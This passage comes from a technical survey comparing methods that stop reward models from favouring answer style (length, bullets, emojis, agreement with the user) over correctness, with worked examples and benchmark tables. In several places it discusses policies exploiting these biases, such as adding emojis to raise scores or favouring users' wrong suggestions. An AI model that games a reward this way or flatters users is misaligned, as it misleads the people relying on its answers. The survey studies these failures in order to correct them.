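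Zhou and colleagues found that the OffsetBias pairs helped far less on their benchmark than pairs that displayed the features it tests. This is only rough evidence of weak transfer, because the two sets of pairs also differ in other ways. Their benchmark would suit a proper test because it sorts biases into groups. One group has seven biases about surface qualities such as length, tone and formatting, and another has two about cues to gender or race. A developer could leave a whole group out of the added pairs and then test on it, which would be harder than training on bold type and testing on emojis.

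### An unseen style in the worked case

The worked case gives some idea of what to expect if we add a third weight, g, for emojis. Suppose that every correct answer in the original pairs has both bullets and emojis, every wrong answer has neither, and the correct answer wins 80% of the time. The data then determine only the sum a + b + g = 1.386, and training that starts with all three weights at zero brings each to 0.46.

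The table shows the final weights after a developer adds pairs without emojis. The correct answer again wins 80% of the time, except in the ties.

| Pairs added | a (correct) | b (bullets) | g (emojis) | Correct plain beats wrong with emojis | Emojis beat plain, both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 50% | 61% |
| Correct plain against wrong with bullets | 1.16 | −0.23 | 0.46 | 67% | 61% |
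| Ties between bullets and plain | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 50% | 67% |
| Content damaged, style constant | 1.39 | 0 | 0 | 80% | 50% |

Training on opposed pairs with bullets does not change the reward model's bonus for emojis. The model still gets better at preferring a correct plain answer to a wrong one with emojis, because it now gives correctness more weight. A developer who measured only that accuracy would wrongly conclude that the model had become indifferent to emojis too, when a policy could still raise its score by adding them to every answer. A test on a left-out style therefore needs ties as well as opposed pairs.

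Adding pairs that differ only in bullets and are labelled as ties increases the reward model's bonus for emojis. Once the model stops rewarding bullets, it has to fit the original preferences using only correctness and emojis. Lamparth and colleagues saw a similar effect in a policy, which expressed more confidence after they penalised length.

Pairs with damaged content do best here because they determine the weight on correctness, which leaves no remaining preference to attribute to either style. This is the strongest argument for approaches like Crome, which edits substance without specifying any styles. But the result depends on the labels. If the correct answer is preferred in 90% of the added pairs instead of 80%, both style weights fall to −0.41.

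The table assumes that the model represents bullets and emojis separately. A real reward model may represent both partly through one feature, such as "looks like a polished chatbot answer", and training against bullets would then reduce the emoji bonus too. Only experiments can show how much the two representations overlap.

### Lessons from text classification

Researchers working on text classifiers encountered this problem several years earlier. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews without making unnecessary changes. These edits resemble the pairs with damaged content because they change the substance and leave the rest alone.

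The team then trained two versions of BERT, a 2018 language model, on 3,400 reviews each. The first was trained only on original reviews, and the second on a set in which half the reviews were edits.

| Accuracy (%) | Originals only | Half edits |
|---|---|---|
| Original film reviews | 90.2 | 88.5 |
| Edited film reviews | 86.1 | 95.1 |
| Amazon product reviews | 80.0 | 85.1 |
| Twitter posts | 79.3 | 82.9 |
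| Yelp reviews | 85.3 | 89.4 |

The gain on edited reviews is unsurprising, but the gains of 4 to 5 points on other websites are good evidence of transfer. A simpler classifier trained on the originals had also learned to associate "horror" with bad reviews and "romantic" with good ones. Workers left such words unchanged, so in the combined data the words appeared equally with both labels and lost their influence. This happened without anyone having to list the words, which is consistent with the last row of the emoji table.

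Kaushik and colleagues also checked for traces of editing and found that BERT could tell edited reviews from originals 77% of the time. These traces did little harm because some reviews were edited from positive to negative and others from negative to positive. Many of the reward-model datasets lack this protection.

The results were less encouraging for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) found in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* that edited examples helped no more than the same number of ordinary ones, and sometimes made models less robust to difficult test examples.

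### Why narrow edits can backfire

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer an explanation. In their example, a photo caption describes a woman whose two children are eating pizza. The sentence "The two children near the lady are eating something" follows from it. A worker changes "eating" to "drinking", and the sentence now contradicts the caption. Every other word appears with both labels, so a classifier trained on this pair learns to rely only on the verb. It then misses the contradiction when someone changes "two" to "three". With ordinary training data, it might have learned to use the number too.

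The same thing can happen to a reward model. Suppose a good answer about February 2100 needs both the right number of days and the right rule about century years, and split the weight a into a₁ for the number and a₂ for the rule. The original pairs fix a₁ + a₂ + b at 1.386. If the rewriter only ever changes the number, and the correct answer wins 80% of those pairs, a₁ rises to 1.386. That leaves a₂ + b = 0, and both weights go to zero because the data never separate the rule from the bullets. The added pairs have then removed the reward for sound reasoning along with the reward for bullets. If the correct answer wins 90% of the time, a₂ falls to −0.41 and the reward model penalises a sound rule.

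Joshi and He prove that, in a linear model, adding edits is worse than adding none when the edited features carry too little of the genuine signal. They put the threshold at about 77% of the signal. Solving their equations as printed gives 50%, but the qualitative result is the same.

To test the idea, they sorted edits into types and trained each classifier on a single type. Each training set for the inference task had 1,400 examples, half of them edits. The table gives accuracy on four of the six types they tested.

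| Training data | Insertions (%) | Word swaps (%) | Changed quantities (%) | Negation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 74.9 | 75.2 | 74.4 | 69.3 |
| Insertions | 79.3 | 67.8 | 66.3 | 55.0 |
| Word swaps | 68.6 | 79.7 | 69.9 | 66.0 |
| Replaced phrases | 76.4 | 77.1 | 71.3 | 66.8 |

Training on insertions raised accuracy on insertions by 4 points but lowered it on negation by 14. In 11 of the 15 combinations where the test type was absent from training, the edits did worse than ordinary data. Training on replaced phrases transferred best, probably because the category is broad enough to include many of the others.

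The pattern reversed on the paper's second dataset, BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage. Edits beat ordinary data in 10 of the 12 combinations with an unseen type. Edits made up only 7% of the BoolQ training set, so plenty of ordinary examples remained to teach the features the edits left out. Joshi and He say less about this result, but it matters for reward models because developers who mix counterfactual pairs with ordinary preference data are closer to this case.

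Using more types of edits also raised accuracy on a different inference dataset when the size of the training set was fixed. The edits were less useful to a stronger base model. On that dataset, they raised BERT's accuracy from 59.7% to 60.2% but lowered that of RoBERTa, a better-trained successor, from 73.8% to 70.0%.

The later paper *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) replaced minimal edits with looser, larger changes to film reviews, made by a language model. Classifiers trained on these rewritten reviews beat those trained on the crowd workers' edits in most tests on other kinds of text, but did worse at classifying other human edits. Looser editing has a drawback for reward models, since a rewriter with more freedom will change the style along with the substance.

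These experiments mostly concern kinds of substance absent from the training data. They suggest that a reward model trained on a few kinds of planted error may become worse at noticing others. They provide less evidence on whether a model that learns to ignore one style will also ignore another.

### Training on paraphrases alone

Wu and colleagues came closest to testing reward models on styles left out of training. They reasoned that nobody can list every way an answer might vary, so they trained on one general kind of variation, paraphrase, and tested on all 28 changes in their benchmark, reWordBench.

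Their training data, HelpSteer2, gives each answer a rating s instead of comparing two answers. Llama 3 70B wrote a paraphrase y′ of each answer y, and the reward model minimised

(r(x, y) − s)² + 10 · (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

The second term penalises any gap between the scores of an answer and its paraphrase, so it works like a tie pair with a squared loss. The table compares this model with one trained in the ordinary way. The last two columns show how many accuracy points each model lost on the benchmark's altered items.

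| RewardBench section | Training | Original items (%) | Altered items (%) | Lost to paraphrase | Lost to other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Ordinary | 93.6 | 78.3 | 5.0 | 15.9 |
| Chat | Paraphrase | 90.5 | 82.6 | 1.4 | 8.3 |
| Chat Hard | Ordinary | 70.6 | 54.1 | 6.6 | 17.1 |
| Chat Hard | Paraphrase | 66.4 | 57.7 | 6.4 | 8.9 |
| Safety | Ordinary | 84.6 | 75.3 | 11.8 | 9.1 |
| Safety | Paraphrase | 78.9 | 73.1 | 3.9 | 5.8 |
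| Reasoning | Ordinary | 86.6 | 65.9 | 4.9 | 21.9 |
| Reasoning | Paraphrase | 84.9 | 69.1 | 5.5 | 16.6 |

The loss from other changes shrank in every section, and by nearly half in Chat and Chat Hard. Wu and colleagues call this generalisation remarkable, since typos, stray quotation marks and compressed code look nothing like paraphrases. Much of the improvement came from the penalty. When they dropped the penalty and just gave each paraphrase the same rating as its original, this loss fell only to 13.3 points in Chat Hard.

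Part of the improvement comes from lower accuracy on the original items, though. On Chat Hard, the gap between original and altered items narrowed by about 8 points, 4 of them because the model did worse on the originals. On Safety, the model did worse on both.

It is also odd that the model became no steadier under paraphrase in Chat Hard and Reasoning, since paraphrase was the only change it had trained on. If it had learned to ignore wording and extended that to typos, its steadiness under paraphrase should have improved first. The penalty may instead have made the scores smoother in general, which would help against small changes of any kind to the input.

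The bigger limitation is that most of the changes affect both answers alike. The benchmark therefore mainly tests whether rankings stay the same under such changes, and a reward model could do well on it while still preferring a wrong answer with emojis to a plain correct one. A few changes do add misleading cues about which answer is correct, such as the comment "# bad" on every line of the correct code and "# good" on every line of the incorrect code. Separate results for these changes would be more informative than the average.

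In best-of-64 sampling and related tests, answers chosen using the paraphrase-trained reward model beat those chosen using the ordinary one in up to 59% of comparisons. Llama 3 70B judged the comparisons and had also written the paraphrases.

### Crome under the same changes

Srivastava and colleagues tested Crome on 23 of these changes. The benchmark wasn't public, so they rebuilt it with advice from its makers. Crome's training pairs contain no typos, quotation marks or misleading comments added on purpose, so these all count as unseen. With the pairwise 9B model, average accuracy rose by up to 9.1 points, and Crome did best on 21 of the 23 changes.

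Crome does better than RRM on the altered items mainly because it was already more accurate on the original ones. Crome's accuracy fell by 19.78% relative to its score on the original RewardBench, and RRM's fell by 21.54%. Their original averages were 87.8% and 82.5%, so these drops put Crome at about 70% and RRM at about 65% on the altered items. Crome therefore leads by between 5 and 6 points on both versions.

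Crome is still quite fragile. The fall from 88% to 70% removes nearly half of its advantage over guessing, and the changes that cause it shouldn't affect the ranking. With the open model Gemma 3 27B as the rewriter, Crome scored 67.9% on the altered items against RRM's 64.7%, and did better on 18 of the 23 changes.

### Which ties reach furthest?

Besides Crome's standard ties, which place answers under an unrelated question, Srivastava and colleagues tried ties between an answer and its paraphrase, and matched-content ties, where the worse answer is given the content of the better one. They also tested a mixture of unrelated-question and matched-content ties, and a version with no ties.

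Every version with ties beat the version without them. Ties under unrelated questions gave the best average on RewardBench, 5.4% above RRM. Ties with matched content did best on reWordBench, with a gain of 12.5%, though the baseline for that figure is unclear. The mixture did not come first on either benchmark.

The reWordBench result is consistent with a weakness of ties that use borrowed answers, which is that a model can still reward style in on-topic answers. Ties with matched content prevent this because both answers address the question and their differences in style come from real answers. Many items in RewardBench's Chat Hard section have an off-topic wrong answer, which favours ties that teach the model to recognise off-topic answers. Choosing between the two kinds of tie on RewardBench alone would therefore probably favour the one that corrects the style bias less broadly, but this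 is an inference from averages because neither benchmark reports results by style.

*BiasReducer* compares broad and narrow pairs more directly. It fine-tunes five finished reward models in two ways, once with RRM's borrowed answers and once with pairs that each vary a named attribute, mixed with ordinary data. The table shows average gains in points on three outside benchmarks. One of them, Arena-StyleConflict, consists of human votes in which style favors one answer but the voter preferred the other.

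| Benchmark | Borrowed answers | Named attributes |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, Hard split | +4.2 | +2.0 |
| Arena-StyleConflict | +4.8 | +4.2 |
| JudgeBiasBench | +4.6 | +3.5 |

Borrowed answers did better for four of the five reward models on all three benchmarks. For RM-Mistral, the named pairs did better on all three, by 15.0 points to 7.2 on Arena-StyleConflict. This is decent evidence that a developer loses little, on average, by not naming styles. It is weaker evidence about unseen styles, because the benchmarks include length and formatting, which are among the attributes that *BiasReducer* names. Both kinds of training were baselines for a third method, so they may not have been carefully tuned.

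### Biases that survive in current reward models

Developers of recent reward models have curated their data to reduce the preference for long answers. In *One Bias After Another* (March 2026), Fein and colleagues found that all five models they tested still had the length biases described earlier, along with several others. This suggests that correcting one bias does not easily correct others.

- Uncertainty: all five preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer with "I'm not entirely sure" in front. Hedging a correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%.
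- Position: the models favoured answers in certain places in a list of options, with deviations of 2% to 28%.
- Agreement with the user: on questions that a model otherwise got right, a wrong suggestion from the user led it to favour that wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases.
- Familiar writing: scores correlated with how closely an answer resembled the output of particular language models. The average correlation was only about 0.1, but it reached 0.4 for some.

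This is only indirect evidence about counterfactual pairs, because curating data is different from adding pairs. It does show that addressing a bias toward one style can leave biases toward other styles in place.

The study also sorts biases by how easily they can be corrected. Fein and colleagues averaged a model's internal activations over texts with a property and over texts without it, took the difference as a direction, and removed that direction from the activations before the model computed its score. This substantially reduced the biases for length and uncertainty, and reduced the position bias in three models. Removing all of these directions together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

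The same treatment couldn't reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other harm. Whether a user is right depends on the question, so no fixed penalty on agreement can be correct. Familiar writing also appears too entangled with the content for a single direction to capture.

A bias with a simple internal representation is probably also easier to train away with added pairs, and two styles that share a direction should improve together. But pairs about bullets or length seem unlikely to help with a bias toward agreement. The result of a left-out-style test could therefore depend on which style the developer leaves out, which is a reason to rotate through all of them.

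### New subjects and new base models

Papers on reward models often report that a repair "generalises", but many of these claims mean only that the repair carries over to new subject matter, or that its data works on a new base model, when the style stays the same.

The gains seem to transfer fairly well across subjects. Fein and colleagues built their length direction only from school maths answers. Removing it cut the correlation between length and score on RewardBench 2 from 0.61 to 0.07 in the oldest of their models. For best-of-N sampling on chat prompts, however, they built a new direction from chat answers. The paraphrase training also helped on code and maths, even though HelpSteer2 focuses on open-ended conversation.

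There is also some evidence of transfer across base models. Wang and colleagues reweighted existing preference pairs using weights calculated on Gemma 2 9B. The same weights also reduced bias in the 2B and 27B versions, but they worked only partly on Llama 3.1 8B, which comes from a different family.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) suggest in *SteerRM* that their method, which suppresses internal features linked to style, also works for a bias unrelated to formatting. The method can therefore be repeated for a second bias once someone has identified it. But when a policy discovers a new style during training, the developer will not have identified that style in advance.

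## Do methods that add no pairs do as well?

Some methods deal with style without changing the preference data. They reweight existing pairs, add a penalty to the training loss, or adjust the scores of a finished reward model. Two of the more effective methods, DynaCF and SteerRM, still make style-controlled counterfactual copies of answers, but they use the copies to find the bias and never train on them.

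### Giving less weight to pairs that depend on style

*DynaCF*, published in June 2026, makes several copies of each chosen answer, each with some aspect of style removed, such as formatting, surplus length, polished tone or filler. The reward model scores each copy against the original rejected answer. For a pair with margin m and K valid copies, whose margins are m₁ to m_K, the sensitivity is

s = (1/K) Σ |m − mₖ| + μ · (1/K) Σ 1[mₖ < 0]

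The first term is the average change in the margin. The second adds a penalty μ for copies that lose to the rejected answer. Training then multiplies the pair's loss by

w = max(0.1, 1 − s)

Suppose the formatted answer of 28 scores 1.5, the plain answer of 29 scores 1.0, and the answer of 28 without its formatting scores 1.2. The margin falls from 0.5 to 0.2, so s is 0.3 and the pair counts for 70% of its usual weight. If the stripped answer scored 0.8, it would score below the plain answer of 29, and the pair would count for 30% of its usual weight or less.

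In the worked case, labellers like formatting a little. A correct formatted answer beats a wrong plain one 85% of the time, but a correct plain answer beats a wrong formatted one only 70% of the time. Ordinary training gives a = 1.29 for correctness and b = 0.44 for formatting. Without the μ term, *DynaCF* gives a weight of 1 − b to pairs whose chosen answer is formatted and full weight to the rest, whose chosen answer has no formatting to strip. Training then settles at b = 0.21, with a unchanged. The weights return towards 1 as the formatting bonus shrinks, so the correction fades before it starts to penalise formatting. If a developer instead fixed the weights at their values for b = 0.44, b would fall to −0.14.

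But if every correct answer in the data is formatted and every wrong one is plain, reweighting the examples can't separate the effect of formatting from that of correctness. Counterfactual pairs have a clear advantage in this case because they add the missing combinations, such as correct answers without formatting.

With Qwen3-4B as the base model, accuracy on the Hard split of RM-Bench rose from 41.3% to 50.0%, and on Normal, where the style bonus cancels out, it rose from 74.4% to 78.2%. Easy hardly changed. The rise on Normal is unusual for a debiasing method and suggests that the model became somewhat more sensitive to substance. Part of the rise may come from the μ term, which penalises a pair whenever the stripped answer loses, even if the original was already losing. This reduces the weight of pairs whose labels conflict with the model's scores, and some of those labels will be wrong.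 Safety questions also account for half of the overall gain. On Qwen3-8B, Normal rose by only 1.4 points, which could be noise.

The results depend heavily on when the weights are calculated. Weights fixed before training scored 2 to 3 points below ordinary training on all three splits, and weights calculated once after a short warm-up scored about a point below. *DynaCF* attributes these shortfalls to measuring sensitivity before the model has learned which answers to prefer. The full method updates the weights throughout training, which increases compute by about 12%.

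### Setting the weights from a benchmark

*Patterning in Practice*, from September 2026, also reweights existing pairs, but starts from a benchmark result that the developer wants to change. Wang and colleagues train a reward model normally, then repeatedly nudge its parameters at random and record the loss on each training pair and on each RM-Bench split. If a pair's loss tends to rise and fall with the Hard loss, giving that pair more weight should lower the Hard loss. These measurements form a matrix χ with a row for each split and a column for each training pair. The weight of pair j is

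ρⱼ = 1 + α(χ⁺d)ⱼ

where χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of χ, α sets the strength, and d is the desired change in the losses on Easy, Normal and Hard. The team chose d = (2, −1, −2), which deliberately makes Easy worse. About 5% of the weights came out negative, and for those pairs the team swapped the chosen and rejected answers.

RM-Bench is both the target and the test, so the 14.2-point gain on Hard isn't a held-out result. RewardBench 2 is a better check, although the team also consulted it when choosing settings. Accuracy on it fell by 1.4 points.

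The method's side effects show that length is hard to separate from substance using natural pairs. On harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, Easy accuracy fell from 96% to 52%. Wang and colleagues traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a much longer, helpful answer was preferred to a short refusal. The method had cut these pairs' average weight to 0.27 and reversed more than a quarter of them, so the model learned to prefer refusals. Resetting the weights to 1 brought Easy accuracy on these questions back to 83% without reducing the overall gain on Hard. A developer who adds pairs can avoid the problem by comparing a long helpful answer with a short helpful one.

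A finer target, with separate losses for five kinds of question, almost eliminated this side effect. Scores rose by 10.2 points on Hard and 0.6 on Normal, and fell by 5.6 on Easy. However, the RewardBench 2 score fell by 4.3 points.

With the first target, the weights correlate more strongly with length than with any other surface feature, but the correlation is only −0.23, so the method is doing more than penalising long answers. The weights correlate even more weakly with bullets and headings, and that correlation almost disappears among pairs of similar length. The method also benefits from pairs that someone else added, because the Skywork training data include about 8,300 OffsetBias pairs, and the finer target gives these more weight than average. It is also expensive, since measuring the effects took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia's B200 chips, whereas the rewrites for Crome cost about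 $120.

### Penalising any link between score and style

*Beyond Reward Hacking* adds a term to the loss. Wang and colleagues, a different team from the one behind patterning, sort answers into bins by length and penalise differences in how the scores are distributed across bins:

L = Σ log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) + λ Σ MMD(Pᵢ, Pⱼ)

The first sum is the Bradley–Terry loss, and the second runs over all pairs of bins. Pᵢ is the distribution of scores in bin i. MMD, or maximum mean discrepancy, measures how far apart two distributions are:

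MMD(P, Q) = max over f of (average of f under P − average of f under Q)²

where f ranges over a set of smooth functions. This goes further than the penalty in ODIN, which targets only the correlation between score and length.

The penalty is meant to produce counterfactual invariance, but it enforces independence between scores and style across the dataset. If better answers also tend to be longer, a perfect reward model will violate that independence. In the worked case, suppose 70% of formatted answers are correct but only 30% of plain ones. Equal average scores for the two groups require b = −0.4a, so the model has to penalise formatting. Making the full distributions equal also requires a = 0, which removes the reward for correctness. In practice, λ sets a compromise. The team also tried a conditional version that applies the penalty separately to chosen and rejected answers. This should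 do less damage, because quality varies less within each group.

They tested sycophancy by adding the phrase "Yes, you are right." to 80% of chosen answers. With an ordinary reward model, the trained policy used the phrase in all 50 sampled answers for 93% of test prompts. The original penalty reduced this to 63% and the conditional version to 20%. But the user's suggestion was always correct in the prompt template, so the phrase was true. The result shows that the penalty can suppress a phrase, but it doesn't show that the penalty makes a model better at recognising when a user is wrong.

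In a second test, the team trained models to classify reviews after making every positive review mention a particular topic. The conditional version raised accuracy on restaurant reviews that mention price from 71% to 99%, but lowered accuracy on film reviews that mention music from 74% to 56%. The original version raised accuracy on those film reviews to 88%. The better version seems to depend on the data. Neither has a published result on RM-Bench that would allow a comparison with added pairs.

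### Recovering the part of an answer that isn't style

A penalty acts on the score, so style can remain in the model's internal representation. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, try to remove style before training the reward model. They assume that hidden factors generate each text and that only some of these factors depend on a style variable S, such as length. Their first theorem states that the factors that don't depend on S can be recovered, up to a reversible transformation, if the text determines all the factors and changes in S sufficiently alter the distribution of the ones that do. The theorem can hold with only two values of S.

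To find these factors they train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a text into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. With T for the text, Z for all the compressed factors and C for those meant to be free of style, the loss is

L = −E[log p(T | Z)] + β · KL(q(Z | T) ‖ p(Z | S)) + λ · E[HSIC(C, S)]

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second keeps the encoder's output q close to the distribution expected for that style, and the third penalises any statistical dependence between C and S. A small reward model then trains on C alone.

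The theorem has the same problem as the MMD penalty, because it defines the style-free factors as those independent of S. If correct answers tend to be longer, correctness is not independent of length, so the method may discard correctness and still satisfy the theorem's guarantee.

A second theorem needs no style variable. It assumes several labellers who each rely on all the genuine factors plus some irrelevant ones, with no irrelevant factor common to them all. The genuine factors are then the ones that all the labellers share. This approach fails if every labeller shares an irrelevant preference. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that most people prefer structured answers, so the approach could easily count structure as a genuine factor.

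Ng and colleagues compared their method with the MMD penalty on small models built on BERT. This is one of the few direct comparisons between two of these methods. The table shows the lowest accuracy across the different correlations between cue and label used in testing.

| Method | Agreement phrase (%) | Review topic (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 47 | 31 |
| MMD penalty | 54 | 34 |
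| Recovered factors | 63 | 60 |
| Random scores | 49 | 49 |

The recovered factors clearly did best, but 60% is poor for telling positive reviews from negative ones. The compression may well lose much of the content along with the cue. Neither test involves formatting.

### Changing the scores of a finished model

SteerRM, from March 2026, does not require training the reward model. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers in Markdown, each with a copy that had the same words but no markup. They ran both versions through a reward model and used an auxiliary network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break its internal activations into many separate features. They then identified the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to Markdown. During scoring, they set those ten to zero and rebuilt the activations from the remaining features.

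Across six reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B, the average score rose by 7.3 points on Hard but fell by 5.1 on Easy and 1.0 on Normal. We would expect this pattern if a style bonus were removed without improving how the models judge content. The gain on Hard is limited partly because a third of the Hard pairs compare a concise plain answer with a detailed plain one, so they contain no Markdown to suppress.

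Sun and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which subtracts the average difference between the Markdown and plain activations. On one Skywork model this raised Hard from 47.3% to 81.5%, but Normal fell from 74.9% to 54.0% and Easy to 20.8%. The drop on Normal means the model lost most of its ability to compare answers in the same style, which the Hard score alone would not show. The trade-off was milder when they took the features found in the Skywork model and suppressed them in a different model, Tulu, where Hard rose by 28.4 points and Normal fell by 10.4.

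The same procedure worked on politeness. Adding polite phrases to rejected answers lowered the Skywork model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and suppressing politeness features raised it to 66.0%.

CIRM, the method in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (April 2026), finds the neurons whose activity correlates most with five features: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold type and words repeated from the prompt. During scoring it fixes each of these neurons at its median value, so differences in style can't affect the score through them. CIRM avoids the usual loss on Easy, as the paper reports, but mostly because it changes very little. On Hard, it raised GRM, a model with 2 billion parameters, by 1.9 points and lowered FsfairX by 0.8.

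One of the paper's baselines subtracts 0.001 from the score for every character in the answer. On RM-Bench, this raised FsfairX's accuracy by 9.7 points on Hard and 1.4 on Normal, and lowered it by 6.0 on Easy. Another baseline estimates the typical score at each length and subtracts it, which raised Hard accuracy to 80.1% but lowered Easy from 88.4% to 59.6%. The simple per-character penalty did about as well on RM-Bench as SteerRM, and any more elaborate method ought to beat it.

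However, when the team used FsfairX to label data for training a Llama 3 policy with DPO, the length penalty lowered the policy's plain win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 49.7% to 46.9%, while CIRM raised it to 51.2%. CIRM's gain probably didn't come from reducing bias, because FsfairX with CIRM chose the longer answer and the bolder answer slightly more often than FsfairX alone.

### Making the judge list the differences

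A generative reward model writes out an assessment before giving a verdict, so it can be supervised more directly. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, November 2026) trains such a model to list the differences between two answers, mark each as material or immaterial, write criteria based on the material ones, and then judge. Length and formatting count as immaterial unless the prompt asks for them. This addresses the objection that a numbered list is sometimes part of a good answer, which strict invariance to formatting cannot do.

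The training signal comes from a much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, which analyses existing preference pairs. It writes the criteria from its list of differences without seeing the full answers, so that it can't easily invent criteria to justify a first impression. The team keeps only the analyses that reach the same verdict as the original label. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

R = 1[verdict correct] · (1/K) Σ sᵢⱼ

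where K is the number of reference points in the larger model's analysis, and sᵢⱼ, between 0 and 1, measures how well point i in the trained model's output matches reference point j. Each point can match only one other, and surplus points earn nothing, so a long list of vague differences doesn't help. A wrong verdict earns zero however good the reasons.

The method adds no counterfactual pairs, but it adds a great deal of new supervision because the larger model judges what matters in every pair. It is closer to Crome, which also transfers a language model's knowledge, than to reweighting. Chen and colleagues report 76.1% overall on RM-Bench with Qwen3-8B, but their main comparison does not give separate Easy, Normal and Hard scores. A model could also write down the right differences and still base its verdict on the formatting. Stripping the formatting and checking whether the verdict changes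 would test this directly.

### Curating millions of pairs

The expensive alternative is to collect far more preference data and select it carefully. Skywork-Reward-V2 selected 26 million pairs from a pool of 40 million, using human and machine labour, and trained reward models on them. The table compares these models' RM-Bench scores, which Wang and colleagues reproduce in the patterning paper, with those of other models built on Qwen3-8B.

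| Training of Qwen3-8B | Data | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | HelpSteer3 | 90.3 | 76.6 | 49.8 | 72.2 |
| *DynaCF* | HelpSteer3 | 90.4 | 78.0 | 54.4 | 74.2 |
| RightDiff | Selected from 109,000 pairs, plus a larger model's analyses | – | – | – | 76.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 26 million curated pairs | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 82.6 |

Curation did best by a wide margin. It beat ordinary training by 9 points on Normal, which suggests much better judgement of content, but it still left a gap of 22 points between Easy and Hard. Fein and colleagues also found that recent models trained on curated data, including some from this series, kept several other biases. Even so, curation may reduce the need for added pairs, since He and colleagues' styled pairs barely improved on ordinary ones for a small model from the series.

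### How the methods compare

The table shows the change in RM-Bench score, in percentage points, compared with the same model without the method. Only the last row uses added pairs.

| Method | Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DynaCF* | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | +3.8 | +8.7 | +4.1 |
| *DynaCF* | Qwen3-8B | +0.1 | +1.4 | +4.6 | +2.0 |
| Patterning, three losses | Gemma 2 9B | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 | −0.4 |
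| Patterning, fifteen losses | Gemma 2 9B | −5.6 | +0.6 | +10.2 | +1.7 |
| SteerRM | Six Llama 3.1 8B models, average | −5.1 | −1.0 | +7.3 | +0.4 |
| CIRM | GRM 2B | −0.5 | +0.4 | +1.9 | +0.6 |
| CIRM | FsfairX | +0.5 | 0.0 | −0.8 | −0.1 |
| Length penalty | GRM 2B | −2.7 | +0.1 | +5.6 | +1.0 |
| Length penalty | FsfairX | −6.0 | +1.4 | +9.7 | +1.7 |
| OffsetBias pairs | FsfairX | −4.5 | −2.5 | +7.1 | 0.0 |

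Most comparisons between rows are unfair because the starting models differ, and a model that begins at 34% on Hard has more room to improve than one that begins at 54%. The choice of base model can matter more than the method. The Llama 3.1 8B version of Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 86.5% on Hard and the Qwen3-8B version scored 70.1%, though both were trained on the same 26 million pairs. That difference is larger than any gain in the table. Patterning also had an advantage because it used RM-Bench to set its weights, which none of the others did in their main results.

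The FsfairX rows are more comparable because Park and colleagues started from that model when they trained on their OffsetBias pairs. In these rows, the length penalty, which needs no training, beat the pairs on Hard, Normal and the overall average. That is a poor result for an early set of pairs, but the before and after scores for OffsetBias come from different papers, and those pairs mostly teach a model to reject off-topic or faulty answers. The result is also little evidence about newer methods. Crome, the strongest candidate among them, has no RM-Bench results, as the patterning team points out.

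*DynaCF* comes closest to a comparison on equal terms. It also trained on the style-stripped copies, using the same base model and data. Each copy was labelled as better than the original rejected answer, and the coefficient λ sets the weight of these extra pairs.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | RM-Bench | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.0 | 83.2 | 63.5 |
| Weights only | 73.1 | 85.5 | 66.1 |
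| Weights and added pairs, λ = 0.1 | 72.6 | 85.0 | 65.7 |
| Weights and added pairs, λ = 0.3 | 71.8 | 84.5 | 65.1 |

Adding the pairs made every score slightly worse, and more so at the higher setting. *DynaCF* takes this as support for using counterfactuals only as probes. The result is reasonable evidence against adding this kind of pair on top of the weights, but it doesn't show that weights are better than pairs, because no run used the pairs without the weights. With both, the model may have been corrected twice for the same bias and started to penalise style, but we can't tell from the overall scores. The experiment also covers only pairs that strip style from the chosen answer, and not ties or pairs with damaged content, the two kinds favoured in the worked case.

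A fairer test would compare *DynaCF*'s weights, a simple length penalty, and a mixture of ties and damaged-content pairs on the same base model and dataset, with several runs of each. The pairs should do best on Normal, since they add information about correctness that the other two methods lack. If they don't, a developer would have little reason to pay for the rewriting.
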